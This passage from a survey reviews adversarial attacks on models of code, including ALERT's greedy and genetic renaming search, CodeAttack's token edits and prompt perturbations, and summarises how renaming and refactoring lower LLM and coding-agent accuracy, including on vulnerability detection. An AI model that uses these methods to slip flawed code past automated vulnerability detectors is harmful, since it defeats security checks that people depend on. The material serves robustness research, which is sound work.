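ALERT gets its candidate names from a masked language model for code, much as BERT-ATTACK does for words in sentences. The model splits a name such as "index2dict" into "index", "2" and "dict" and generates replacements for each piece. ALERT keeps the 30 replacements whose embeddings are closest to the original's.

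The search then combines two methods from attacks on text. It first hides each occurrence of a variable separately, adds up the resulting falls in the model's confidence, and ranks the variables by their totals. It replaces them greedily in that order, as TextFooler does. If that fails, a genetic algorithm starts from the best replacement found for each variable and tries new combinations.

Yang and colleagues describe the attack as non-targeted. They tested it on three tasks: predicting whether a C function contains a vulnerability, deciding whether two Java methods do the same thing (clone detection), and identifying who wrote a Python program. They attacked CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT, a related model that also learns how values pass between variables. For comparison, they also ran MHM with the same list of names.

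| Task and model | Accuracy before | MHM, ALERT's names | ALERT, greedy only | ALERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities, CodeBERT | 63.8% | 35.7% | 49.4% | 53.6% |
| Vulnerabilities, GraphCodeBERT | 63.7% | 55.2% | 72.0% | 77.0% |
| Clones, CodeBERT | 97.0% | 20.1% | 23.2% | 27.8% |
| Clones, GraphCodeBERT | 97.4% | 3.4% | 6.8% | 8.0% |
| Authors, CodeBERT | 90.4% | 19.3% | 30.3% | 35.8% |
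| Authors, GraphCodeBERT | 89.5% | 32.1% | 46.8% | 61.5% |

ALERT was most successful on vulnerability detection, a yes/no task that the models got right only 64% of the time. Authorship attribution, with about 70 possible answers, was the only task where an attacker could choose which wrong answer to aim for, but it had only 132 test programs.

A later re-evaluation, *An Extensive Study on Adversarial Attack against Pre-trained Models of Code* (2023), was less favourable. It reports an average success rate of 20.3% for ALERT over three tasks, and finds that attacks that use more natural names tend to succeed less often.

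Yang and colleagues also report that training on ALERT's examples improved robustness by 87.6% for CodeBERT and 92.3% for GraphCodeBERT. Those figures measure the retrained models' accuracy on examples made to fool the original models, whereas Zhang and colleagues ran new attacks on their retrained models.

### Behaviour can be guaranteed, naturalness can't

A compiler uses the name of a local variable only to match each use with its declaration. If an attacker replaces every occurrence with a name that appears nowhere else in the program, the matches and the program's behavior stay the same. Software can check both conditions from the code alone. No such rule exists for replacing "film" with "movie", because nobody has a formal definition of a sentence's meaning to check the new version against.

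To preserve the guarantee, ALERT renames only local variables that the code sample defines, and skips any that share a name with a field of a data structure.

People can still disagree about whether a new name is good. Yang and colleagues showed four experienced programmers 100 short C functions, each altered in three ways, with the new names highlighted. The programmers rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that each name "looks natural and preserves the original meaning". ALERT's names averaged 3.95, and MHM's averaged 1.86 according to the paper's results, though its introduction gives 2.18. When MHM used ALERT's list, its ratings were only slightly below ALERT's, so the list, rather than the search, made the names natural.

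A rating of 3.95 is just under the 4 that Morris and colleagues required for an altered sentence to count as keeping its meaning. Missing that threshold matters less for code, because the altered program still does the same thing.

This holds only if the question is about a program's behaviour. A programmer's choice of names helps identify the author, so a program with ALERT's names is no longer entirely the author's work. The authorship results are therefore less clear evidence of error than the clone results.

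### CodeAttack: edits that can break the program

Jha and Reddy's attack, CodeAttack, can change much more than names. It hides each piece of the code in turn to find which ones most affect the model's output, then replaces those with suggestions from CodeBERT. A replacement must be of the same kind as the original (a keyword for a keyword, a name for a name), but it may have one more or one fewer operator. Jha and Reddy compare such changes to typos.

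These edits can change what a program computes or stop it from compiling. Jha and Reddy couldn't compile their samples, which were fragments, so they asked three annotators to check the syntax by hand. The syntax was correct in 70% of the altered C# samples, 60% of the Java and 76% of the Python. These rates were higher than those for TextFooler and BERT-ATTACK, but correct syntax doesn't show that the behaviour is unchanged. Unlike MHM and ALERT, CodeAttack doesn't ensure that a program behaves the same after the edits.

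The attack is untargeted and succeeds if the quality of the output falls. These results are for CodeT5, a model that writes code and descriptions of code. The scores for summaries are BLEU, and those for the other two tasks are CodeBLEU, a version of BLEU for programs.

| Task | Score before | Score after | TextFooler, success | BERT-ATTACK, success | CodeAttack, success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
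| Translating C# into Java | 74.0 | 61.7 | 28.3% | 75.8% | 89.3% |
| Repairing Java | 61.1 | 53.2 | 58.8% | 94.3% | 99.4% |
| Summarising PHP | 20.1 | 11.1 | 64.6% | 78.4% | 82.8% |

The attack had a success rate of 99.4%, but the repair score fell by only eight points. Even some of that drop may not come from errors by the model. If the attack changes a plus to a minus, a faithful translation should contain the minus, but the score compares it with a translation of the original program.

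Annotators rated the altered code 4.14 out of 5 for how well they could understand it, and 0.71 out of 1 for consistency with the original. In a mixed set of altered and original samples, they judged 72.1% to be original. Jha and Reddy don't report what share of the samples was altered. If half were altered and the annotators recognised every original, they would have mistaken about 44% of the altered samples for originals.

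### Changing the request instead of the code

Many models write programs from an English description, so an attacker can again edit ordinary words. In *On Adversarial Robustness of Synthetic Code Generation*, Anand, Kayal and Singh (2021) tested three models that turn short descriptions into programs in a simplified version of Lisp. All their attacks were black-box and untargeted, with about 200 examples of each kind. The table compares one earlier model, SketchAdapt, with the two transformers they built.

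| Edit to the description | SketchAdapt, errors | Transformers, errors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.2% | 3.2% and 3.7% |
| One word replaced by a synonym | 5.7% | 8.1% and 8.1% |
| Active voice changed to passive | 70.2% | 24.9% and 24.4% |
| Variables given new names | 48.0% | 42.5% and 42.5% |
| Variables' names exchanged | 70.0% | 67.7% and 67.2% |

Substituting synonyms did little harm. Anand and colleagues replaced only one word per description, because further replacements introduced words outside the models' vocabulary and made the grammar worse. Even a single replacement could sound odd. For example, "what is reverse of elements" became "what equals reverse of elements". Two students rated the naturalness of ten altered descriptions at 3.90 out of 5, compared with 4.25 for the originals.

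The variable edits had a much larger effect, but unlike renaming variables in a program, they change the correct output. When the description asked for the length of "b" instead of "a", one model still wrote a program for "a", which is a real error but not an adversarial example. Variables nearly always appeared in alphabetical order in the training data, so the models had probably learned the order instead of using the names.

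Typos in a programming prompt need similar care, since a typo in the code itself can make the task impossible. Jain, Day and Can (2026), in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, therefore put typos only in the docstring, the text at the top of a Python function that describes what it should do. They kept the function's first line and its indentation unchanged. Each typo either doubled a letter or replaced it with one next to it on the keyboard, so the numbers in any worked examples did not change.

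Jain and colleagues gave OLMo-2 7B, a small open model, many misspelled copies of each of the 164 problems in HumanEval, a set of short Python tasks. They measured how often at least one of $k$ copies led to a correct program. The model did better with clean prompts and some randomness in its answers than with the misspelled ones. It did worse when they kept the text intact but split it into unusual tokens.

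The typos were a point of comparison, not an attack. The measure counts a problem as solved if at least one of $k$ copies works, even if the others fail, but an attacker needs only one failure.

### Current models and renamed programs

Most of the recent tests apply a fixed kind of renaming and measure its average effect, as Belinkov and Bisk did with typos. They don't search for damaging names, so a determined attacker might do more harm than these tests measured.

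Le, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *When Names Disappear*, had four models predict the output of programs before and after renaming. These are the accuracies on 96 solutions to competition problems, averaged over five runs:

| | Original | Numbered placeholders | Lookalike strings | Terms from another field | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.9% | 75.5% | 68.7% | 72.1% | 82.3% |
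| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 99.3% | 94.5% | 88.4% | 89.7% | 93.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 99.3% | 98.6% | 91.8% | 98.6% | 97.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.2% | 65.3% | 56.4% | 63.9% | 75.5% |

Placeholders are names like "var1", and a misleading name might be "compute_max" for a function that adds. Surprisingly, misleading names did the least harm on average. Strings that are hard to tell apart did the most harm, which suggests that the models' errors came more from losing track of the variables than from being misled about their purpose.

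Le and colleagues offer another explanation, that familiar names help a model recall memorised outputs. To test it, they changed the programs' inputs and counted how often a model still gave the old output. GPT-4o did so on 13 of the competition programs with the original names, 5 with lookalike strings and 2 with misleading names. The models seem to have memorised some answers. But if accuracy fell because they could no longer recall those answers, misleading names should have lowered GPT-4o's accuracy more than lookalike strings did, and they lowered it far less.

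Renaming had a larger effect on summaries. On a set of classes with descriptive names, GPT-4o's score fell from 87.3 to 58.7 out of 100. Its summary of a Minesweeper game no longer identified the game and instead described the code line by line. Part of the drop hardly counts as error, since the original names contained much of the information the summaries were meant to include.

Other studies broadly agree that names matter, but by differing amounts:

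- *Post-Hoc Attention Steering of Large Language Models for Robust Code Understanding* (2026) finds that behaviour-preserving edits lower output prediction on two much larger sets of Java cases (1,922 and 1,378).
- *Adversarial Attack Classification and Robustness Testing for Large Language Models for Code* (2025) compares edits of different sizes on HumanEval. Five of six models coped best with changes to whole statements and worst with changes to words, including variable names.
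- In *Combining Static Code Analysis and Large Language Models Improves Correctness and Performance* (2026), random names made models miss 4 to 5 percentage points more of the algorithms they were looking for. The models also raised fewer false alarms, perhaps because a method called "sort" that sorts in some other way could no longer mislead them.
- *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026) looks at small models' confidence in their wrong answers. Misleading names lowered it on 26 of 50 tasks and raised it on 24.

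### Finding vulnerabilities

Models that look for security flaws vary just as much. *SoK* (2025) reports that renaming lowered the accuracy of every kind of model it tested, and that a model's accuracy on clean code was a poor predictor of its robustness. In *Revisiting Pre-trained Language Models for Vulnerability Detection* (2025), most models did worse after behaviour-preserving edits, but UniXcoder lost only 0.1% on average.

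The largest effects come from a test of coding agents. In *Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis*, Zhu, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) gave agents the source code of real projects with a known flaw. To succeed, an agent had to produce an input that crashed the flawed version but not the repaired one. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, using the company's coding tool Codex, succeeded 63.3% of the time on the original code and 23.3% after renaming. Reformatting the code made no real difference (66.7%). The average success rate over six mechanical edits, including these two, was 49.7%.

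Zhu and colleagues also collected 21 kinds of reorganisation that programmers routinely make. These lowered the same agent's average to 36.8%. Across six combinations of model and tool, including some with Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Sol, the average fell from 32.8% to 20.4%. Even with four times the budget, GPT-5.6 Sol still did about 20 points worse on the reorganised code.

Unlike renaming, these edits are not guaranteed to preserve a program's behaviour. The researchers ran each project's own tests and checked that the known crash still occurred, but these checks can miss differences that no test covers.

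The test was also small. The success rates mostly move in steps of 3.3 points, as they would with ten tasks and three runs of each. The researchers also chose tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol could solve in their original form, so almost any change to the code was more likely to hurt that agent than to help it. This may be why reversing some of the edits also lowered its success rate, but it doesn't explain why renaming lowered the rate by 40 points when reformatting didn't lower it at all.

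Renaming was also among the easier edits to undo, since an agent can work out sensible names from the code. When GPT-5.6 Sol was told which edit had been made and could rewrite the code before looking for the flaw, it regained an average of 25.9 points on the mechanical edits, but only 3.5 on the programmers' reorganisations.
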